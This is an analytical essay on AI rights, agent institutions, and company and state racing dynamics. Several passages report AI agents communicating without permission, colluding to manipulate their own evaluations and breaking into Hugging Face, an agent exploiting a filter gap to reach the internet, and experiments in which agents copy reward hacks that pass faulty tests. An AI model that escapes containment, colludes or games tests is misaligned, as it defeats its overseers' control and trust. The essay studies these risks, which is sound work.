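The total also depends on how long trade lasts. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives later gains less value, and say that including it would generally only increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade has a probability q of being the last, the expected total is 3/q, which exceeds 5,000 only if q is below 0.06%. The risk that trade ends must therefore be below about 20% a year for parties that trade daily, and about 3% for those that trade weekly. Larger gains per trade would allow a higher risk.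 Rapid AI progress, however, gives both sides reason to doubt that today's arrangements will last.

There is some evidence that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people and states in these studies could all hurt one another and all had something to sell.

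### What people would have to sell

People might still have something to sell even if AI did every job better. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Economists call this comparative advantage. Similarly, an AI system short of computing chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing time for more valuable work.

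Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. Goldstein and Salib note that the value of an AI's next-best use of its time would set human wages. If an AI can do a person's daily work with computing time that would otherwise earn $5, nobody has a financial reason to pay the person more than $5. If that computing time would earn $5,000, the person could become rich. The argument from comparative advantage fails altogether if AI systems are short of something people need to live, such as energy, because they would then gain more by taking the energy than by hiring people who consume it.

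Peace can also leave people with very little. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave them more than that. If AI systems instead had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, they could expect about 98% from fighting. Peace would then be possible only if humans accepted about 2%.

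Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights so that AI systems do not become that strong. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence. It could also require them to record how they use computing power. They would have no right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the system escape control, even if it had done no damage yet.

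Salib and Goldstein conclude that the rights would reduce danger on balance, but their model assumes that conflict is almost certain without the rights. If developers could control the systems without granting the rights, letting the systems accumulate wealth might create a new danger. They answer that a system that needs only some extra money to become dangerous was never really under control. That may be true, but such a system would be hard to identify in advance.

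The model treats all AI systems as a single player, so it does not depend on competition between them. Competition could get people better terms, as long as the AI systems do not collude.

### What happens when agents watch each other

There is already evidence that AI agents can cooperate without permission. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to work in isolation. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks and organised attempts to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 of them took part in the break-in. All the agents belonged to one company, so the incident does not show that agents with competing owners would do the same.

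In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what agents do when they see another agent cheat. The 17 experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. In many experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, which marked code that passed the visible tests as accepted.

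The following results come from several of the experiments, all with the model GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
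| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Some agents cheated without seeing an example. When agents working alone read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). This difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

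Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating reached 30% after three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12% when they posted warnings. When the networks moved to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

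These results count against the idea that agents will keep each other honest merely because they are numerous and can see one another. The results are more encouraging about agents assigned to check others' work. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, even though it was the same model as the workers. However, a third of the workers still copied cheats it had rejected.

Different models may also behave differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than its OpenAI rival.

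The experiments did not test rivalry, because the agents were teammates and none could gain by exposing another. A competitor's agent might have looked harder for cheating and reported it, or copied it to avoid falling behind. Most of the agents also ran on the same model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### Institutions for AI agents

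If the agents' roles and the labels on their work matter this much, better rules might make the same agents behave better. Törnberg proposes seven principles for such rules, drawn from research on how people manage shared resources, build knowledge and run organisations. The main example is a scientific journal whose authors and reviewers are AI agents.

| Principle | In the journal | What could go wrong |
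|---|---|---|
| Contribute to shared goods | Operators earn the right to submit papers by having their agents review others | Agents write superficial reviews or collude |
| Hold authority to account | Editors gain power through good decisions, and authors can appeal | Established editors entrench themselves |
| Separate different functions | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound, separately from how much attention it deserves | The separate parts coordinate badly |
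| Keep judgements independent | Reviewers use different models and record their verdicts before seeing the others | Different models still make the same errors |
| Reward criticism and correction | Agents earn credit for repeating studies and finding mistakes | Pointless challenges bury the useful ones |
| Keep humans in charge of goals | People set research priorities and agents choose the methods | Agents pursue what is measured and miss other discoveries |
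| Learn and adapt | People compare different rules and revise them | Rules that work alone fail in combination |

Keeping judgements independent addresses the problem of copies that share blind spots. Törnberg would also hold responsible the people or organisations that operate the agents, because an agent can be copied or replaced and may not care about its reputation. This gives a court somebody to penalise, but only if every agent has an identifiable operator.

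Törnberg admits that rules designed for people may not work for AI agents, and suggests testing them on matched groups of agents that differ only in the rules they follow. Törnberg also runs an experimental journal, MoltJournal, which uses five of the principles. Experiments on matched groups would be much easier than comparing two countries with different laws, but they would be less informative when applied to superintelligent agents, which might recognise the experiment. The principles also leave people in charge of the agents' goals, so they do not remove the need for human control.

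### Losing influence without losing a war

Even if AI systems held one another in check, people could lose influence over all of them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has described an economy in which automated companies trade mainly with one another and gradually stop serving human needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of loss of influence could end in an existential catastrophe even without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough.

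Competition can push people out of decision-making, because a company that waits for human managers to approve its decisions may lose customers to one that lets AI decide. As AI takes over more work, people also lose the bargaining power that comes from being able to withhold their labour. Kulveit and colleagues expect that states funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent their citizens, and that markets would increasingly serve AI activity as AI systems came to control more resources. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long slowdown would give people more time to adapt, but there is little sign of one in 2026.

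Goldstein and Salib reply that voters would demand redistribution rather than starve. If taxes and transfers gave people enough money, they would remain the economy's main customers, so companies would still make what people wanted. Governments could also break up companies with too much market power, as the United States did with Standard Oil. If one private company owned all the AI, voters could tax it heavily or take it over.

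They also dispute the comparison with oil states that ignore their citizens. Those governments own the oil and need few people to extract it. If citizens owned the AI, the government would depend on them for revenue, and they could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production. This is a good reply as long as the owners can switch their AI off. It is weaker if AI systems also run the tax office and the police.

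The reply is also hard to reconcile with the proposal to let AI systems own property. If AI systems own 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while people's grows by 5%, they will own half after about 34 years. A yearly tax of 12.5% on their wealth would stop their share from growing, but it would take three quarters of each year's gain. Salib and Goldstein themselves warn that extortionate taxes would undermine the benefits of giving AI systems property rights. People gradually lose their economic influence if the tax is too low, but too high a tax may remove AI systems' reason to prefer trade over conflict.

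Somebody also has to keep the tax in force. Goldstein and Salib recognise that if every AI system had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could buy elections. They suggest denying the vote to AI systems that merely serve their owners, capping the share of votes that AI systems hold, or limiting how many copies anyone may make. AI systems could still influence politics in other ways, such as by advising the officials who write the law. Salib and Goldstein concede that the parties to a contract cannot credibly promise not to capture or destroy the institutions that enforce it. Courts and police would therefore need enough power to enforce the law against the AI systems that competition was supposed to restrain.

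## Why competing companies go faster than they would choose together

Competition between AI companies also affects how fast they build AI. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Their companies kept building stronger models, apart from some short pauses.

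Companies race when they develop AI faster than they would choose if one rule bound them all. One reason they race is that a company that slows down alone bears the whole commercial loss, while everyone shares the gain in safety. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. The experts rated competitive dynamics, which include races between states, as severe as any other risk. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that these dynamics would cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years.

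The formal argument goes back to a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes and extends. In the model, several teams of differing ability each choose how much safety work to do. Safety work slows a team down, and the fastest team wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone. Each team can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety a little, but its rivals do the same, so the winner is likely to be less safe than the teams would have agreed to be. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about their positions in the race.

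### The value of a month

In that model, teams choose how safe to be. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, companies instead choose how fast to go. Gan models three companies during a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company picks a fixed share of its computing power to use for research that makes models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

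A catastrophe at any of the three companies ruins them all. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. A company that finishes the takeoff period earlier is more likely to win the prize.

The risk of catastrophe adds up month by month. If the companies run a 1% risk every month, the cumulative hazard reaches 0.12 after twelve months, and the chance that a catastrophe has happened by then is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Delay lowers the risk by giving safety research more time, and in Gan's main case a year of that research reduces the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. But delay also raises the risk because the company spends longer with each dangerous model.

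Gan calls the net effect of another month of delay the value of a month, V. If V is 8%, the extra month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.08. In the main case, V is high when the companies are going fast and falls as they slow down. If the companies learned nothing from safety research, V would be negative, because delay would only prolong the danger.

### The racing condition

The companies' choice of speed depends on V and four other quantities:

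- r, the discount rate, is what a company loses by receiving its reward a month later (0.25%).
- N is the number of companies (3).
- κ, the contest sensitivity, measures how much a head start helps in winning the prize. At 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
- π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake (0.5).

Suppose a common rule makes every company finish a month later. Each company loses r by waiting, but no company's chance of winning the prize changes, and the cumulative hazard falls by V. The companies gain from slowing down as long as V is greater than r, so the best common pace is the one where V = r, or 0.25% a month.

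A company that slows down alone benefits less from its delay. It causes only a third of the industry's hazard, so a month's delay reduces the total by V/N. It still loses r by waiting, and it becomes less likely to win the prize. A month's delay lowers its one-in-three chance by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth 1.5 times the company's whole expected stake, so this reduces the stake by 2.5%. In general, the reduction is κ(N − 1)π/N.

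The company stops slowing down when the benefit of another month equals its cost:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing condition:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

Gan rounds this to 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the figure under a common rule. If all three companies waited one more month at that point, the probability of catastrophe would fall by about two percentage points, from 75% to 73%. No company waits the extra month alone, because it would get only a third of that reduction and would fall behind the other two.

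### What follows for speed and risk

Gan's main results are as follows. The safety share is 5% except where stated.

| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One of the three slows to the common-rule pace | 35% at each rival | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
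| Three race with a safety share of 25% | 75% | About 16 months | 53.6% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

At first, the common rule nearly halts AI progress. AI still advances because, in the model, computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies decide. After 69 months they have about 2,900 times as much as they started with, so even 0.06% of it is more than their entire original supply.

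One company's restraint achieves only about 27% of what the common rule would. Its rivals also slow down somewhat in this example, but they don't always. When one of N companies slows slightly, Gan finds that its rivals also slow if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business that each company keeps, and speed up if it is worth less. With three companies the threshold is three times that business, which is exactly what the prize is worth in the main case.

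The 75% is an assumption, not an estimate of the danger from AI. Gan took both this figure and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. The model therefore can't show that companies are racing at this pace, only how much more slowly they would go under a common rule if the assumptions were right.

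### Why audits leave the race as fast as before

In Gan's model, whether companies race does not depend on audits. The White House Accord commits companies to audits and other controls but does not limit their speed, so in the model each company gains as much as before by finishing early.

The audits could still reduce risk by making companies do more safety research. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, but the same share under a common rule would reduce it to 4.1%.

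When research becomes safer, companies offset part of the improvement by speeding up, because another month of delay prevents less harm but still makes them lose as much ground to competitors. Suppose audits made safety research 25% more productive. The risk would fall from 75% to 63% if companies kept their old pace, but only to 66% once they sped up.

The model may exaggerate this effect because it leaves out income from customers during the takeoff period. With a 25% safety share, companies put the other 75% of their computing power into capability research and none into serving customers, which no real company could afford. Gan also doesn't model how well auditors do their work. An auditor with the power to stop a training run would limit speed directly, but the Accord doesn't give auditors that power.

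### Why publishing everything would slow the race

Gan finds one alternative to a common rule that would slow companies to the same pace: every company immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities. This is surprising, because one would normally expect sharing discoveries to speed up research.

If rivals can use every discovery immediately, research no longer improves a company's chance of winning the prize. Each company's research brings everyone's finishing date closer and raises everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so the company weighs the full V against the full r. Its best choice is then V = r, as under the common rule. If sharing discoveries made research more productive, companies could keep that pace with less research.

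Real publication falls short of this in several ways. A company that publishes a discovery six months late has a six-month head start, which brings back part of the contest. Companies can also keep some research private. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could use the published findings without publishing their own. The only catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so it omits the danger that published findings would help people who want to cause harm.

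### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan also repeats the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. Racing companies then accept another month of delay if it reduces the hazard by 1.7%, which is about seven times the reduction required under a common rule, compared with 33 times in the main case. A common rule would lower the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8%. This reduction of about 21 percentage points is much smaller than in the main case but still large.

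The main reason for racing also differs between the two cases. In the main case, the risk would fall from 75% to 12% if speed no longer helped a company win the prize. If the contest stayed but each company counted all the hazard from its own research, the risk would fall to 33%. The two causes reinforce each other, so no single percentage fairly describes how much either contributes. In the 25% case, making companies count all their own hazard would slow them more than removing the contest.

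Surveys of AI researchers give a median probability of 5 to 10%. Gan argues that the figure for full-speed development should be higher than these general estimates, but the model does not fit probabilities below about 11.8%, where impatience and the shared hazard alone would push companies past the assumed pace, even without a contest. At 5%, another month of delay at that pace would reduce the hazard by only 0.31%, barely more than the 0.25% lost by waiting. Someone who accepts the 5% figure has much less reason to want a common rule, at least for the companies' sake.

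The common rule in the model is best for the companies, but not necessarily for everyone else. Counting the deaths and losses a catastrophe would cause outside the companies would favour going slower, and counting the benefits of earlier medicines would favour going faster. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period and that companies never change their research share in response to a rival.

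### When companies can restrain each other

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh drop that last assumption. In their model, two companies can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and a disaster is possible only while the leading company's capability is ahead of safety.

In an example with invented numbers, safety advances at half the companies' maximum speed. Racing at full speed adds 20 percentage points a year to a company's own profit growth and takes 10 points from its rival's. If both race, each company's profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety, at half speed, their profits grow by 5% a year and there is no risk of disaster. For simplicity, the yearly risk is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety.

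If the risk is below 5% a year, the extra growth is worth more to the companies than safety, and they race. Between 5% and 10%, both would prefer to slow down together, but they may race anyway, because a leader that expected its rival to race regardless would lose 10 points of growth by slowing down, to avoid a risk of less than 10%. Above 10%, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even against such a rival, so the companies can no longer be expected to race in all circumstances.

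Fudenberg and Koh find that self-interested companies can restrain themselves without a government if the danger is great enough. Restraint is more likely if safety research advances quickly and the companies care more about the future. But a company whose capabilities are already far ahead of safety may keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that once there are enough companies, all of them may race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. They may do so even if reaching AGI would do the winner more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a company suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try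 to win.

Suppose five companies are racing to build AGI, and whichever wins has an even chance of causing a disaster. The winner gains 100 if there is no disaster, and every company loses 150 if there is one. Even the winner can expect to lose 25, so all five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if the other four continue, a company that leaves can expect to lose 75, while one that stays can expect to lose 65 because it might win, so all five stay in the race.

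The disagreement is mostly about whether one company can lower the risk by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on the leader, so a leader that slows down can remove it for a time. In the five-company example, the other four would cause the same risk even if one slowed down. Gan's model falls between these cases because each company causes a third of the hazard. The events of 2026 look more like Gan's model, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents involving their own models. But the most capable future system could still pose more danger than all the others combined.

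Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a company can convincingly commit itself to caution, but in Gan's model they might speed up. The models can't settle which would happen, because nobody has measured how large the prize is compared with the rest of a company's value.

### What companies can see of each other

Mutual restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that hides its new AI models for a year can race for that year before its rival notices, and it keeps the lead it gains. In the example above, with a risk of 6% and a discount rate of 12% a year, restraint can't last if companies can hide their progress for more than about three years. With a risk of 5.5%, the limit is about a year and a half.

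Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could work inside each company and report on its unreleased models. A company may be more willing to hold back if it can see that its rivals are doing the same, and Gan's model leaves out this use of audits. Under the Accord, however, audit findings go to the audited company's own board.

More openness also has a drawback, as Armstrong and colleagues' result suggests, because a company can learn from it that it is losing. In the laboratory experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development. Participants were also much more likely to choose it if their rival had chosen it in the previous round. Seeing a rival's progress might therefore help companies that are level stay level, but push a company that is behind to take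 more risks.

### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice. It disclosed the first pause on 18 August, weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards models for good results, on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that, while smaller runs continued. Tighter security had brought "great cost and delays", and monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered.

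The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in a filter meant to keep it off the internet and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company expects to "hit pause" again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

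OpenAI accepted real delays with these pauses, although no law required them. This disproves the simplest version of the racing account, in which no company ever slows down alone. Shortly before the August announcement, Anthropic had said that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

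But in models of a race, a company can still stop when stopping serves its own interests. In Gan's main case, finishing a month later costs a company 2.75% of its stake, so an 11-day delay costs about 1%. For a company valued at $1.4 trillion, as OpenAI reportedly was, that would be about $14 billion. That might be worth paying to prevent another break-in, which could bring lawsuits and new restrictions.

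The models leave out this motive because, in them, a catastrophe hurts every company equally. When OpenAI's agents break into somebody's servers, OpenAI suffers much more than its rivals, so it has good reason to fix its containment but less reason to slow down for a danger the whole industry shares. Both pauses followed failures of OpenAI's own containment. The laboratory experiment fits this pattern, since participants made fewer unsafe choices when their own risk was highest.

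The pauses were also narrow. OpenAI launched a range of new products on 29 September, during the second pause, Basu reports. In the newsletter that discussed its slower pace, OpenAI announced that it had joined a project to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in Ohio. More computing power would help it make up lost time later, much as it helps the slower companies in Gan's model.

The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the break-ins. This fits the racing account better than the pauses do. If the report is accurate, the company slowed down only after the harm had become public. But one newspaper report can't establish why the executives acted as they did, and companies with no rivals also ignore warnings.

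OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back some models from general release and offered them first to selected partners. This can prevent misuse, but a company can still use a withheld model to develop the next one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, longer secrecy makes mutual restraint harder. They also assume that a system creates no risk until a company deploys it, but the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing.

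A company can publicly support a slowdown and still race, because it may sincerely want a rule that binds everyone while refusing to go first. OpenAI says it will argue for a common international approach to deciding when AI developers should slow down or halt, even if models then improve less quickly. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes the industry will slow down, even as AI speeds up the company's own research. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, says companies may support such rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Critics suspect that the leading companies also want rules that protect them from new competitors, and the companies may well have both motives.

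Stronger evidence against racing would be a company slowing down for many months, without an incident of its own, while a rival pulled ahead, or rivals slowing down in response to such a company. The closest case so far comes from a Chinese newspaper, 北京商报, whose *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. But the newspaper describes this as a response to Anthropic's own incidents, not to OpenAI's restraint.

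The US government could impose a common rule on all American companies. But when reporters asked Donald Trump about AI safety in September, he said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and he intended to keep it there.

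## The lack of an authority above states

The US government has the authority to bind American AI companies to a common rule but has chosen not to. No such authority exists above states. No court or police force can make the United States or China stop training a model, and either country can veto any binding resolution of the UN Security Council.

A change of government could close the domestic gap but would not create a world police force. The international gap also helps keep the domestic one open. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to foreign competitors.

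### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Scholars of international relations call the absence of an authority above states "anarchy". States still trade, sign treaties and mostly keep them, but a state under attack cannot count on anyone to rescue it, so it must protect itself. This creates a security dilemma even among states that only want to be left alone. If one builds up its army for defence, its neighbour cannot be sure of the purpose and builds up its own, so both spend money and neither is safer.

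AI makes the dilemma worse because progress is easy to hide. States can count missile silos by satellite, but they cannot detect an improved training method that way. The same model may also help design both medicines and weapons, so its owner's claim to have peaceful aims is weak evidence.

Even a state that could see its rival's models would struggle to judge how much they would help in a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that measurements of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about which was stronger, and both could enter a war expecting to win. One might also not know that the other had already broken into its computers.

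States may also fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead. In most arms races, a state that falls slightly behind can catch up. If AI systems began to build their own successors, a lead of a few months might grow until the leader could find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles and destroy them all at once. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, arguing that countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. Even if they are right, a government that fears a first strike may be quicker to launch its own weapons in a crisis.

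### Three dangers of a race between states

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. Either country might lose. The race might start a war, because it would push armies to automate decisions, perhaps even about nuclear weapons, and leave leaders less time to think. And people might lose control of the AI, because it is faster and easier to build a powerful system without regard for safety. Arms races have always carried the risks of defeat and war, but the risk of losing control is new, and that would be a disaster for the winner too.

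States have sometimes attacked a rising rival before it became too strong. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI at present. Many policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. An attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. An AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

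Some people conclude that the United States should race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the country slow down for safety when it mattered most, and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that an American government would use its lead to slow down for safety. The second assumption looks especially weak after Donald Trump's remarks in September about not "putting on brakes".

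It isn't clear that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they trace much of the talk of a race to American sources, including technology companies that benefit from it. The US government has also allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China, which would be unlikely in an all-out race. However, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan does not show what the Chinese government intends, but a security dilemma can arise without hostile intentions. If the United States acts as though China were racing, China may decide that it has to race too.

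### A game between two states

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally capable states each choose whether to race or pause. Winning the race is worth 100 and losing it is worth nothing. If both pause, slower and safer progress is worth 60 to each. Unless people lose control of the AI, a state that races alone wins, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. Each state that races raises the chance of losing control by 20 percentage points, and losing control harms both states equally.

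The table shows what a state can expect as the value of losing control changes and everything else stays the same.

| Value of losing control | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as losing the race) | 60 | 80 | 0 | 30 | Both race |
| −120 | 60 | 56 | −24 | −18 | Both pause, or both race |
| −200 | 60 | 40 | −40 | −50 | Both pause |

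In the top row, a state gets more by racing, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore race and get 30, although they would get 60 if they both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

At −120, a state that raced against a pausing rival would get 56 instead of 60, so neither has a reason to break a mutual pause. But a state that expects its rival to race still does slightly better by racing. The game now has two equilibria, mutual pausing and mutual racing, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. A state will pause only if it is more than 60% sure that the other will too. At −200, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

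In this example, a mutual pause is stable only if the value of losing control is below −100, and a mutual race stops being stable only if that value is below −150. A government could therefore sincerely believe that an AI takeover would be slightly worse than domination by its rival, and still race.

### Whether self-interest could lead to a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a more detailed model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

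In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes every precaution and runs no such risk. The pause is temporary, and one of the two states still wins. In the main example, racing while an equally capable rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%.

The model measures the cost of losing control against the value of a safe win, so a cost of 5 means that losing control is five times as bad as a safe win is good. For equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds:

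| Situation | Both race if the cost is below | Both pause if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser still gets 30% of the value, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the thresholds, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes a pause easier, because states gain less advantage by skimping on safety.

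The result can differ when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice. The weaker state can raise its chance from 12% to about 38% by racing while the leader pauses. If the harm from losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the weaker state races. A lead can therefore make the leader more careful, as Aschenbrenner hoped, without making the weaker state more careful.

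Roussel and colleagues think the world may be closer to a moratorium than people assume, because governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite warnings from researchers, opinion polls, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. This evidence is rather weak. Public worry does not show how a government weighs the danger against the prize, and the US government has since become more hostile to regulation. In the model, progress in AI may also work against a pause. It makes the danger more vivid but reduces the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Halving that uncertainty roughly quadruples the cost at which pausing becomes the only stable outcome.

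The model also assumes that each state chooses once, acts as a single rational player and agrees with its rival about the cost of losing control. The last assumption matters a great deal because, in the main example, a state that put the cost at 10 would pause whatever its rival did, while a state that put it at 1 would race. The less worried state would probably win, and everyone would share the risk it took. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and treat checking that a rival has paused as a separate practical obstacle.

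### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state that does not trust its rival to pause could threaten to wreck the rival's project. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that states build a system of deterrence on such threats. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a dangerous AI project before it succeeds.

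The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems carries out AI research entirely on its own. A rival would respond first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks and, if those failed, with physical strikes on data centres. The rival must be able to see that the recursion is under way and do enough damage to stop it, and the racing state must believe that the rival would attack.

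Hendrycks and Khoja think the necessary targets exist because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot for a state to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is also lax enough for foreign intelligence services to follow their work.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that the trigger is hard to recognise and comes too late. AI's role in research grows gradually, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. For example, Claude has taken on a growing share of Anthropic's research, but it is hard to say which month of 2026 would have justified sabotage. A foreign government would also have to track such changes through espionage.

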